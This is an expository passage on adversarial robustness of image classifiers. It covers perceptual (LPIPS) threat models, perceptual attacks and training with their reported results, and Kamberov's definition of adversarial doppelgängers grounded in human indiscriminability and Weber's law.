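Here φ(x) is the vector of normalised activations that x produces in the LPIPS network. The neural perceptual threat model is the set of changes within this bound, with the same ε for every image.

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, had gone further by no longer requiring attacks to start from an original image. They proposed a contest in which a model had to label each image a bird or a bicycle, or abstain, and an attacker could submit any image. The attacker won if every human judge agreed on what the image showed and the model gave the other label. Models could abstain on every attack but had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary images. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

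If a conspicuous sticker on a photograph of a bird makes a classifier label it "bicycle", the photograph is an unrestricted adversarial example, because everyone still sees a bird. It is outside the perceptual threat model because the sticker is easy to see. The unrestricted threat model is closer to what a real attacker could do, but people have to judge every attack, and Brown and colleagues planned to accept at most ten a day from each team. Adversarial training needs new attacks for every batch of images, so it needs a limit that a computer can check.

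### Searching within the bound

Laidlaw and colleagues designed two attacks to maximise the margin loss, which is the highest score the classifier gives to any wrong label minus its score for the correct one. A positive margin loss means the classifier mislabels the image.

Perceptual projected gradient descent (perceptual PGD) adapts ordinary projected gradient descent to an LPIPS bound. Under an L2 bound, the best small step simply follows the gradient of the loss. LPIPS is more sensitive to some pixel changes than to others, so the best step is the one that raises the loss most for a given LPIPS distance. To find it, the attack treats the loss and the activations as linear near the current image. Let g be the gradient of the loss, η the size of the step, and J the Jacobian of φ, a matrix that records how fast each activation changes with each pixel value. The problem and its solution are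 then

$$\max_\delta\; g^\top\delta\;\;\text{subject to}\;\;\lVert J\delta\rVert_2\le\eta,\qquad \delta^*=\eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}g}{\lVert J(J^\top J)^{-1}g\rVert_2}$$

Suppose an image has only two pixels and LPIPS is ten times as sensitive to the second as to the first. If the loss gradient is (3, 6), an ordinary L2 attack changes the second pixel more. The perceptual step divides the gradient by the squared sensitivities, 1 and 100, which gives (3, 0.06), so it changes almost only the first pixel. For the same LPIPS distance, it raises the loss about four times as much as the L2 step.

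For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, JᵀJ would have 150,528 rows and as many columns. The attack avoids building this matrix by approximating the solution with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which requires only the matrix's products with particular vectors. Returning to the allowed region is also approximate, because the images within an LPIPS bound form an irregular, non-convex set, meaning that a straight line between two points in the set can pass outside it. Newton's method usually finds a point inside the bound in two or three steps.

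The Lagrangian perceptual attack replaces the hard limit with a penalty for exceeding it:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert_2-\varepsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows in proportion to the excess outside it. With λ = 10, for example, an image that exceeds the bound by 0.1 incurs a penalty of 1, so going that far improves the objective only if it raises the margin loss by more than 1. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and runs a full search. If the result is outside the bound, the attack multiplies λ by ten and searches again, up to five searches in all. If the final image is still outside, the attack applies the same projection as perceptual PGD.

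### Training on perceptual attacks

Perceptual adversarial training puts the LPIPS bound into the usual min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x',x)\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

The inner search has to run again for every batch, so training uses a faster version of the Lagrangian attack. This version raises λ from 1 to 10 during a single search and skips the final projection, so some training images end up outside the bound. On CIFAR-10, adding the projection during training cut one classifier's accuracy against a union of four attacks from 21.9% to 5.8%. Laidlaw and colleagues found that training with the projection at a bound of 0.5 gave much the same results as training without it at 0.4, so part of the method's success came from training on larger changes than the stated bound allows.

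The LPIPS distance can be computed with a separate network, such as AlexNet, or with the classifier itself. Laidlaw and colleagues call training with the second option self-bounded. In self-bounded training, the set of images within the bound changes as the classifier learns. The metric also shares all of the classifier's errors, so the bound can exclude adversarial metamers that an attack should find.

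One comparison suggests that the problem is serious. The Lagrangian attack left a perceptually trained ImageNet-100 classifier 39.6% or 53.8% accurate, depending on the projection method, when the classifier itself was used to measure distance, but only 4.2% or 2.4% accurate when AlexNet was used. Laidlaw and colleagues had set the bounds at 0.25 and 0.5, respectively, to make them roughly comparable, because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large. Any remaining mismatch is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. They used AlexNet for all their main tests, which at least held every classifier to the same standard.

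### Results from 2020

The main measure was union accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every attack in a group. The ImageNet-100 group had five attacks: L-infinity noise, L2 noise, changes to the values that JPEG compression stores, warping and recolouring. Perceptual training used none of them. All the classifiers were ResNet-50s, a standard architecture.

| Training | No attack | Warping | Recolouring | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Union | Lagrangian attack |
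|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual, self-bounded | 72.6% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

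Perceptual training raised union accuracy to 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training. Nearly all of the gain over L2 training came from warping and recolouring. On the other three attacks, L2 training matched or slightly outperformed self-bounded perceptual training.

On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues left out the JPEG attack. They were also able to train a classifier on all four remaining attacks, using the most damaging one at each step.

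| Training | No attack | Union of four | Lagrangian attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| All four, most damaging | 84.0% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, self-bounded | 82.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

The self-bounded version did about as well as training on all four attacks, in a quarter of the time and without using any of them in training. The AlexNet version did better, at 27.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.6%, compared with 94.8% after ordinary training. This is a serious drawback, because it mislabels more than one in four ordinary images even without an attack.

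Some of the loss in accuracy on unaltered images depends on the training settings. The self-bounded classifier had 82.4% accuracy on these images because training attacked only the images it already labelled correctly. When training attacked every image, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 74.5% and union accuracy rose from 21.9% to 26.8%. The difference between the two versions of perceptual training had less to do with the choice of network than with the size of the bound. AlexNet-bounded training used a bound of 1.0. When Laidlaw and colleagues reduced it to 0.7, union accuracy fell to 16.7% and accuracy on unaltered images rose to 80.0%.

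The Lagrangian attack still defeated all of these classifiers, leaving the most robust one with 2.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100 and 9.8% on CIFAR-10. In the same-different study, people called 27% of the attack's pairs different at this bound, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs, so not all of the changes were imperceptible. But the attack had changed the classification of about 70% of all the ImageNet-100 photographs from correct to incorrect, and excluding 27% of those would still leave successful attacks on about half of all the photographs. The study used only ImageNet-100, so it didn't test whether people could see the changes to CIFAR-10 images.

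### Why one bound covers several kinds of attack

No single pixel-norm limit can sensibly cover noise, warping and recolouring. In the fence example, a sideways shift of one pixel had an L2 norm of 116.4, while the L2 attack on ImageNet-100 had a bound of about 4.7. A bound wide enough to cover the shift would be about 25 times as large and would also allow an attacker to erase the fence, so no classifier could stay correct under every change within it.

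By contrast, a single moderate LPIPS bound can include most of the images that the five attacks produce. A classifier that labelled every image within that bound correctly would resist all five attacks without having trained on any of them.

This explanation is incomplete, since perceptual training falls far short of that goal. The Lagrangian attack finds errors inside the bound for almost every image. The test attacks on CIFAR-10 were also partly outside the training bound. Their average distance was 1.13 by AlexNet's measure, where the training bound was 1.0, and 0.88 by the self-bounded classifier's measure, where the bound was 0.5. Training makes the classifier resist weaker searches in and around the region, and this resistance extends to several kinds of attack because the region contains some of each.

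Laidlaw and colleagues also reported that nearly every image vulnerable to L2 noise or warping was vulnerable to the Lagrangian attack, while the images vulnerable to L2 noise only partly overlapped with those vulnerable to warping. The partial overlap helps to explain why L2 training does little against warping. The near-complete overlap is weaker evidence, because an attack that succeeds on almost every image will succeed on almost all the images that any other attack does.

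The AlexNet version resisted warping on CIFAR-10 better than a classifier trained on warping itself (64.5% accuracy to 53.9%), probably because it trained on larger changes. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the limit for the warping-trained classifier, its accuracy against the original attack rose to 76.1%, though its union accuracy was still only 0.2%. Perceptual training also helped a little with random damage such as blur, fog and noise. On such images from ImageNet-100, the self-bounded classifier lost on average 37% as much accuracy as AlexNet, compared with 41% after L2 training and 55% after ordinary training.

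### A stronger search, and how large the bound should be

Robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked an AlexNet-bounded ImageNet-100 classifier with a general-purpose solver for constrained problems. Unlike the usual attacks, which stop after a fixed number of steps, the solver checks whether it has met the constraint and whether further progress is likely. Within the bound of 0.5, it fooled the classifier on all the validation photographs, compared with 97.0% for the Lagrangian attack and 38.5% for perceptual PGD.

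Laidlaw and colleagues had done much better with perceptual PGD, reducing a classifier of this type to 31.1% accuracy, so the attack seems to be sensitive to its settings. Withstanding perceptual PGD alone is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust. Under ordinary norm bounds, the solver could take about ten times as long as a standard attack, so Liang and colleagues recommend it for testing rather than training.

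They also measured the robustness radius of 85 photographs, meaning the smallest LPIPS distance at which the solver could find an error. Every radius was far below 0.5, and they concluded that 0.5 is too large for a reasonable bound. This doesn't follow, because a bound is too large if it allows changes that people notice, and a classifier's errors are no evidence about that. The small radii show that the classifier fails well inside the bound, where changes are presumably harder to see, which makes its weakness more worrying.

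The radius is still a useful measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of ε. If researchers separately measured how far each photograph can change before people notice, they could compare the two distances image by image.

### Attacks that penalise visible change

Other attacks use SSIM or LPIPS as a penalty in the same way. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) uses SSIM, which is also awkward to optimise because it is a product of two factors, so the attack limits each factor separately. The brightness factor is 1 minus a fraction. The fraction's numerator is the squared difference between the two images' means, and its denominator is the sum of the squared means plus a small constant. The pattern factor has the same form, with the mean-subtracted images in place of the means. As long as the two images are not strongly anti-correlated, each limit defines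 a convex set, which makes the search much easier. The attack adjusts the image and the penalty weights together, raising a weight whenever the image breaks the corresponding limit.

The test used an MNIST classifier trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. An attack within that bound succeeded on 7% of images. The SSIM attack and the older elastic net attack, which penalises the L1 and L2 norms, each succeeded on almost all images. Both methods altered one handwritten 3 by nearly the same amount in all three norms (about 10.9 in L1, 2.7 in L2 and 1.0 in L-infinity). The elastic net version had an SSIM of 0.39 and was almost unrecognisable, while the version refined with SSIM scored 0.58 and was still easy to read.

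This shows that SSIM can filter out ruined images, but the changes were plainly visible, and some pixels went from black to white. The attack therefore preserves the class people see but not the appearance of the image. Its success does not contradict the classifier's training, which covered only changes of up to 0.3.

In *Demiguise Attack*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) added an LPIPS penalty to several existing attacks. The pixel changes were much larger than those of the usual L2 attack, but they looked like shifts in lighting and contrast instead of coloured noise. They compared attacks with different penalties by eye and judged that only the LPIPS version stayed imperceptible. They also gave classifiers the pixel changes without the photograph. ResNet-50 assigned 81% of the LPIPS attack's changes the label of either the original or the altered image, compared with 40% for the L2 attack's.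 LPIPS seems to have steered the attack towards patterns that classifiers associate with objects.

*DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) combines ten existing attacks, most of them designed for norm bounds. At each stage, every attack alters the image, and a weighted average of the results goes on to the next stage. Training adjusts the weights to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label while keeping SSIM high. On one robust classifier for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, DASH averaged a success rate of 99.8% and an SSIM of 0.94 with and without extra defences such as JPEG compression. AdvAD, an attack based on an image-generating diffusion model, had a success rate of 79.1% and an SSIM of 0.83.

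A high average SSIM does not limit the change to any single image. Nafi and colleagues used a penalty because, they write, an image cannot be strictly clipped to an SSIM or LPIPS limit. The simple clipping used for pixel values cannot enforce such a limit, but the projection in Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks does bring images back inside an LPIPS bound, although it requires more computation. In DASH, the total pixel change can also exceed the 7/255 limit on each L-infinity attack, because every stage starts from the previous stage's output.

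### Perceptual distance as a check on norm-bounded attacks

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 limit attacks with a norm and use LPIPS only to measure the perceptual distance afterwards. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports average LPIPS distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for L-infinity bounds of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. At the smallest bound, the standard deviation was 0.07, so the same bound distorted some images considerably more than others. These values probably come from the original LPIPS, which sums weighted squares, and if so, they are not comparable with the bound of 0.5 above.

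*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares an attack with everyday image edits. The attack, with a bound of 8/255, had a mean LPIPS of 0.067. Saving the same image as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. LPIPS exaggerates small shifts, and a crop is mostly a small shift, so the similar scores for the attack and the crop don't show that the two are equally hard to see. The paper notes that close inspection reveals the attack in a minority of images.

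The same kind of check can show which norm-bounded attacks distort images least. An L1 bound limits the total change, so attacks tend to make large changes to a few pixels. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) capped the change to any one value, which forced two such attacks to spread out their changes, and they kept much of their success on ImageNet. With a cap of 4/255, one attack's median LPIPS distance fell by 68% and its median DISTS distance by 62%. With a cap of 8/255, the other attack's distances fell by 38% and 33%, respectively. The paper calls this lower measured distortion, not human imperceptibility, a distinction *RAID* also makes.

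### Newer defences and unforeseen attacks

Recent work on unforeseen attacks often still relies on norms. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies which choices of architecture, pre-training and optimisation help classifiers resist changes they were not trained on. It tests L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks and common corruptions such as blur, but no attack with a perceptual bound, so a classifier could do well on all of its tests and still fail against the Lagrangian attack.

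*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) addresses attacks of unforeseen size. It trains one model that takes the expected ε as an extra input, and tests the model when that ε is wrong. On CIFAR-10, the model remained robust under mismatched values, while classifiers each trained for a single ε lost a lot of accuracy. This would also be useful for perceptual bounds, since nobody knows the right ε for a given image, but the tests vary only the size of the attack, not its kind.

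More training data alone is unlikely to solve the problem. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images and found that robustness grew only logarithmically with the amount of data, so each equal gain requires multiplying the data by the same factor. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets were more robust than models trained on far larger ones.

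### Threat models built from training data

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, proposed a threat model that uses neither a pixel norm nor a perceptual network. Their measure, projected displacement, estimates how far a change moves an image towards a different class. A direction is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the correct label. The threat of a change δ to an image x is

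$$d_{PD}(x,\delta)=\max_{u}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

where u runs over the unsafe directions, each of length 1, and g(x, u) is the distance along u at which the label first changes. A threat of 1 therefore means that δ has gone as far in some unsafe direction as it can without changing the label. If one knew all these directions and distances exactly, a perfect classifier would make no errors below a threat of 1. Norm bounds have no such property, because a large enough norm bound always includes images of another class.

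Nobody knows the exact boundary between classes, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate it from training images. They pick 50 representative images from each of the other classes, treat the direction from x to each one as unsafe, and assume that the label changes halfway. Suppose x is a photograph of a dog, and a training photograph of a cat is at an L2 distance of 100. The halfway point is then at a distance of 50, so a change of length 30 straight towards the cat has a threat of 30/50 = 0.6. A change of the same length at right angles to that direction, or directly away from the cat, adds no threat from that photograph.

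The changes with a threat below any given value form a convex set, which makes projection much easier than with LPIPS or DreamSim. Dividing a change by its threat gives a change with a threat of exactly 1. The method also needs no human judgements of similarity, so it could work for data that people find hard to compare by eye.

To test the measure, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption, at five strengths each, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. A bound on either projected displacement or DreamSim could admit most of these corruptions while excluding changes that turned one photograph into another of a different class, but no L-infinity bound could. Noise, motion blur and extra colour saturation, for example, could all reach an L-infinity norm of 240/255 and leave the subject recognisable.

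However, the unsafe changes in this test were very easy to detect, since each one replaced a whole photograph with another. The test included no small edits that alter the correct label, like the one that turned the 3 on the dog's tag into an 8. Low-threat changes can also be very obvious. Heavy blur, for example, is "safe" as long as the subject is still recognisable. Projected displacement is therefore a model of content-preserving change rather than of what people can tell apart.

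An attacker might also exploit a gap in this definition. With 1,000 classes and 50 images from each of the other 999, the method uses 49,950 unsafe directions. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 values, so at least 100,578 independent directions are at right angles to all of the unsafe ones. Any change made up only of these has zero threat, whatever its size. Most such changes may well be harmless, but the definition does not guarantee it.

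Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six classifiers from RobustBench, a public robustness leaderboard, by adding their limit to an L-infinity bound of 16/255. Robust accuracy rose for all six, from 25% to 32% for the best classifier, a ConvNeXt-L, and from 4% to 17% for an XCiT-L12. Muthukumar and colleagues took the increases as a sign that the new limit removes unsafe changes, but a second limit can only shrink the set of allowed changes, so under a perfect search robust accuracy could never fall, whichever changes the limit removed. Their search was also far from perfect, because it found attacks under the L-infinity bound alone and then projected them into the smaller set. They acknowledge that an attack that searched inside the smaller set from the start would probably bring the scores back down.

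## Defining adversarial doppelgängers by what people can tell apart

Norm bounds, LPIPS bounds and projected displacement all start from a calculation, and researchers then check how well the results match human perception. Kamberov's 2025 conference paper, *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, instead starts with the pairs of inputs that a person cannot tell apart and builds a distance from them.

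### Indiscriminability as missing knowledge

Kamberov takes the basic relation, indiscriminability, from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who treats telling things apart as a kind of knowing. Two inputs are indiscriminable to a person at a given time if the person cannot then activate the relevant kind of knowledge that they are distinct. Activating knowledge means acquiring it, for instance by looking, or using knowledge one already has.

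A person can fail to tell two inputs apart without believing that they are identical. Someone who has no idea whether two photographs differ cannot tell them apart, and neither can someone who correctly guesses that they differ, because a lucky guess isn't knowledge. A participant who answers "different" to two copies of one picture (a false alarm) has not told them apart either, because nobody can know something false. Every input is therefore indiscriminable from itself. The relation is also symmetric, so a person who cannot tell x from y cannot tell y from x.

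The phrase "relevant kind" excludes some ways of knowing. For example, someone who reads the names of two image files may know there are two files, but that knowledge has nothing to do with how the pictures look. Kamberov doesn't say which kinds of knowledge are relevant for images, so whoever applies the definition has to decide.

Three further definitions build on the relation:

- The phenomenal neighbourhood of x, written d(x), is the set of all inputs indiscriminable from x, including x itself.
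- A doppelgänger of x is any other member of d(x).
- An adversarial doppelgänger is an input x for which the classifier gives some member of d(x) a different label. That other member is then an adversarial doppelgänger too.

None of these definitions involves an original image or the size of a change, and none requires an attacker. Two unedited photographs from the same burst qualify if they look the same and the classifier labels them differently.

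### A worked example with Weber's law

Nobody can write down d(x) for a photograph. For simple quantities such as weight or brightness, experiments since the 19th century give a good approximation. Dzhafarov and Colonius recount that Ernst Weber systematically compared weights in pairs before Gustav Fechner founded psychophysics, the measurement of sensation. According to Weber's law, people notice a difference between two levels only if the larger exceeds the smaller by at least some fixed fraction k. The neighbourhood of a level x is therefore

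$$d(x)=\left(\frac{x}{1+k},\;x(1+k)\right)$$

Suppose k is 0.1 for the brightness of a lamp. A viewer can't tell a brightness of 1 from 1.08, a difference of 8%, or 1.08 from 1.16, a difference of about 7.4%. But the viewer can tell 1 from 1.16, because the difference is 16%.

A classifier might label every lamp below 1.05 "dim" and every other lamp "bright". Lamps at 1 and 1.08 are then adversarial doppelgängers, because they look the same but get different labels. Every lamp between about 0.955 and 1.155 has a doppelgänger on the other side of the line. If 1.05 is the official boundary between dim and bright, these pairs are still doppelgängers, but the classifier has made no mistake. An adversarial doppelgänger is therefore not always an adversarial example. The different labels guarantee a mistake only if the two inputs should have the same label.

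### Whether matching carries over

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between x and y and between y and z, it also holds between x and z. Being the same height is an example. The three lamps show that indiscriminability under Weber's law is not transitive.

Poincaré pointed out the same pattern in Fechner's field more than a century ago, in *Science and Hypothesis*. People could not tell a weight of 10 grams from one of 11, or 11 from 12, but they could easily tell 10 from 12. Poincaré thought it absurd that two quantities equal to a third might not equal each other, so he concluded that all three weights must differ and that the senses are too crude to detect the smaller differences. He also described each sensation as surrounded by "a kind of fog" of others that a person cannot distinguish from it, which is close to Kamberov's phenomenal neighbourhood.

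Most philosophers have accepted that matching is non-transitive since Nelson Goodman defended the idea in 1951. In *Looks Non-transitive!*, Chuard and Corry give the example of someone choosing beige paint in a hardware shop. The first chip matches the second and the second matches the third, yet the first and third look different.

Graff resists this view in *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (1997) and develops the case further in *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001). Graff's worry is a paradox about a row of thirty colour patches that runs from red to orange, in which each patch looks the same as the next. If two patches look the same and one looks red, then surely the other looks red too. But applying this rule 29 times implies that the orange patch looks red. Graff regards the rule as a truism and therefore concludes that no row could exist in which neighbours all look the same and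 the ends look different.

This seems to conflict with experience, but Graff has several replies. If a viewer sees the patches two at a time, the fifteenth may look slightly different beside the fourteenth than it does beside the sixteenth, so the comparisons don't form a chain. An appearance can also change without anyone noticing. A friend who has lightened her hair may look different from yesterday, even if nobody notices until she drops a hint. And a spectrum that seems to change smoothly might really look like a million narrow stripes, each slightly different from the next.

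Graff also imagines a viewer who can't distinguish two clock hands less than 90 degrees apart. The clock has three translucent hands, with red at twelve, yellow at two and blue at four. If the yellow hand looks to be in the same place as the red one, the two should look orange together. If it also looks to be in the same place as the blue one, those two should look green. But the viewer can tell the red and blue hands apart, so the yellow hand would have to appear in two places at once. Graff concludes that such a viewer is impossible. Defenders of non-transitivity have to hold that people with normal sight differ from this viewer only in degree, so Graff infers that their account of normal sight must be wrong too.

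Chuard and Corry reply that the truism is compatible with non-transitivity, since patches 5, 6 and 7 can all look red even if 5 and 7 are visibly different reds. They concede that this reply may not work for exact descriptions such as "looks precisely the colour that patch 1 looks". They add that one set of three patches is enough to refute transitivity, so it could fail within part of a row even if Graff is right that no complete row runs from red to orange. De Clercq and Horsten (2004), in *Perceptual indiscriminability*, defend an older proof of non-transitivity by the philosopher Crispin Wright. The proof rests on two assumptions, that changes can appear continuous and that human powers of discrimination are finite. De Clercq and Horsten argue that Graff misread the first and that the second is sound.

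Kamberov's definition can hold under either outcome, because it concerns what a viewer is able to know, while Graff's argument concerns how things look. Graff calls the failure to spot the lightened hair a cognitive failing, not a visual one. For Kamberov, a viewer who cannot notice the change cannot activate the knowledge that there is one, so the two appearances are indiscriminable at that moment. The clock argument also has less force here, because a viewer may be unable to tell whether the yellow hand is in line with the red one even though the yellow hand does not appear to be in two places.

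Experiments also produce non-transitive results when a cut-off decides which pairs count as matching. Suppose a viewer judges which of two lamps is brighter, and random noise blurs each judgement. If the viewer is right 65% of the time for brightness levels of 1 and 1.08, and 65% of the time for 1.08 and 1.16, the usual model of such noise predicts 78% for 1 and 1.16. With a cut-off of 75%, the first two pairs count as matching and the third does not.

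Matching is transitive in some idealised cases. For example, two lights that produce exactly the same three cone totals match, and any third light with those totals matches both. Kamberov notes that studies of visual metamers generally assume that matching is transitive. Kamberov also contrasts people with neural networks, for which matching is transitive if it means producing identical activations at some layer, because identity is transitive. In practice, a search for model metamers only brings the activations close together, and closeness is not transitive for either networks or people.

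Because matching is not transitive, a viewer who can't tell the lamps at 1 and 1.08 apart by comparing them could still work out that they differ by seeing that a third lamp, at 1.16, matches the one at 1.08 but not the one at 1. Goodman proposed counting two things as the same in appearance only if they match exactly the same things. By that standard, any two different brightnesses are distinct, however close, so this example contains no doppelgängers. To keep them, the definition must either exclude inference from a third lamp as the wrong kind of knowledge or assume that the third lamp isn't available at the time.

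### Counting the steps between two inputs

Kamberov turns the relation into a distance by drawing a graph. Each input is a point, and a line joins every two inputs that the viewer cannot tell apart. The graph distance between x and y is the smallest number of lines that lead from one to the other, or infinity if no finite chain of lines connects them. Calling this number d, the perceptual distance is

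$$d_w(x,y)=\frac{d}{1+d}$$

Dividing by 1 + d keeps every distance between 0 and 1. Unconnected inputs are at a distance of exactly 1. With k = 0.1, a chain of n steps can reach any brightness less than 1.1ⁿ times the starting one, which gives these distances:

| Pair of brightnesses | Fewest steps | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1.08 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 1.16 | 2 | 2/3 |
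| 1 and 2 | 8 | 8/9 |

The last pair takes eight steps because 1.1⁷ is about 1.95, just short of 2, and 1.1⁸ is about 2.14. Going from 1 to 4 takes 15 steps, about twice as many as a single doubling, so the count grows roughly with the logarithm of the brightness. This is the form of Fechner's law, under which sensation is proportional to the logarithm of the stimulus.

Every doppelgänger of x is at distance 1/2 from x, and no other input is nearer. Kamberov can therefore say that doppelgängers are always small changes, whatever their pixel norm. This is true only because the distance is defined to be its smallest nonzero value for any two different inputs that people can't tell apart. The paper's supplement also mistakenly states that every distance is 0 or 1/2 if chains connect all inputs. The lamps at 1 and 1.16 are a counterexample.

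### Distance and topology

Kamberov also uses the neighbourhoods to define a topology. A topology specifies which sets of inputs count as open, which is enough to define boundaries and continuity without a measure of distance. The perceptual topology contains every neighbourhood d(x), every overlap of finitely many neighbourhoods, and every union of such overlaps. For example, d(1) runs from about 0.91 to 1.1 and d(1.16) from about 1.05 to 1.28, so their overlap, from 1.05 to 1.1, is an open set. Such overlaps are always ranges of brightness, and no single brightness is an open set.

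The perceptual distance produces a different topology. In a space with a distance, the set of all points less than 1/2 away from x is open. Under d_w, that set contains only x, because everything else is at least 1/2 away. Each input by itself is therefore an open set, so any assignment of labels is continuous, including one that gives different labels to every pair of doppelgängers. This is why Kamberov says the distance does not generate the perceptual topology.

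Kamberov makes a stronger claim about Weber's law, that no distance generates its topology. This is right if the scale has a lowest or a highest value. If the dimmest possible lamp has brightness a, every open set that contains a also contains everything up to 1.1a, which is impossible in a topology generated by a distance. If the scale has neither a lowest nor a highest value, the overlaps include every sufficiently short range, so the topology is the ordinary one on the positive numbers, whether k is 0.01 or 0.5. It therefore doesn't record how large a difference people overlook, which is the information that matters most for adversarial doppelgängers.

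A related claim appears in an earlier version of the work. Kamberov (2024), in *Golyadkin's Torment*, writes that a distance with a fixed cut-off cannot reproduce Weber's law, and proposes a contrast rule instead, under which two levels match if their difference divided by the smaller one is less than k. But the contrast rule is equivalent to

$$|\ln x-\ln y|<\ln(1+k)$$

which is a distance with a fixed cut-off. What fails is a fixed cut-off on the raw scale. With k = 0.1, the neighbourhood of 1 is about 0.19 wide and that of 10 is about 1.9 wide.

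In principle, some distance with a fixed cut-off can always pick out exactly the right pairs, since Kamberov's own distance does so with a cut-off of 1/2. The difficulty, which norms and LPIPS don't overcome, is finding a distance that a computer can calculate from two images and that separates the pairs people can tell apart from those they can't.

### What the definition cannot do

Kamberov's distance doesn't help with that. Under Weber's law, the single number k determines every neighbourhood, but there is no comparable law for photographs, so the only way to learn whether two images are joined is to ask someone. A thousand photographs form 499,500 pairs, and an attack creates new images that nobody has judged. Larger distances are even harder to establish, because showing that two images are three steps apart and not two would require showing that no possible image matches both.

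The distance also has no useful gradient for an attack to follow. As an image moves away from x, its perceptual distance jumps to 1/2, stays there until the edge of the neighbourhood, and then jumps to 2/3. The slope is zero between the jumps and undefined at them. Adversarial training depends on gradient attacks, so it has the same problem. Kamberov acknowledges that robust training would need a way to locate doppelgängers and knows of no current method that provides one, including training that focuses on the most noticeable parts of an image.

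The definition refers to one person's judgement at one time, while anyone who tests a classifier wants to know about people in general. People are better at telling apart faces of their own race and age group, as Kamberov notes, so two faces may be doppelgängers for one viewer and plainly different people to another. Kamberov also counts two images as indiscriminable if they differ only where the viewer isn't attending, and that can include very large changes. If a viewer looks only at the Labrador's face, changing the 3 on its tag to an 8 produces a doppelgänger, even though a classifier that reads tags should now give a different answer.

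As in any same-different experiment, a usable definition has to specify the viewers, the viewing conditions and a detection rate, and each choice changes which images fall in a neighbourhood. A strict definition might require that people do no better than guessing even with unlimited time, while a loose one might accept any pair that most people fail to tell apart in a fifth of a second. An experimenter can observe only whether someone noticed a difference, and has to infer from repeated trials whether that person could.

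Kamberov reports no experiment on people. He claims in a caption that most people cannot tell the two cat pictures apart, but he gives no data and doesn't estimate how common such pairs are. His contribution is to specify exactly what an experimenter would have to look for.

### Measuring a neighbourhood

*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that could find the edges of real neighbourhoods. Earlier researchers usually generated images that a model treats as equivalent and then tested whether people did too. MAME (Multidimensional Adaptive Metamer Exploration) starts from a photograph and changes it along a chosen direction, using each answer from the viewer to set the size of the next change.

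The directions came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Kamao and colleagues passed 1,000 photographs through the network and, at an early, a middle and a late layer, measured how strongly each pair of channels responded together across the whole image. These measurements describe texture more than the position of objects. Independent component analysis, a statistical method, reduced them to three main components of variation per layer. Each component could increase or decrease, giving 18 directions. To move a photograph along one of them, a program adjusted its pixels over 50 steps to shift the chosen component by the required amount while keeping the others roughly the same.

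Eight people took part. On each trial they saw the original and the altered image in random order, then a repeat of one of them, and said which had been repeated. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, with a half-second blank in between. The images appeared 4, 8 or 12 degrees to the side of a central point, and an eye tracker checked that viewers kept their eyes on that point. Two correct answers in a row made the next alteration smaller, and one wrong answer made it larger. This procedure settles at the size of alteration where viewers have an even chance of giving two correct answers in a row, which means they are right 70.7% of the time (√0.5), compared with 50% for guessing.

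As the images moved from 4 to 12 degrees from the centre of gaze, the threshold rose by about 40% for the early and middle layers, but by only about 13% for the late layer, where no two positions differed significantly. A photograph therefore has a larger neighbourhood of images that people can't tell apart from it when it is seen in peripheral vision, at least for changes to fine texture.

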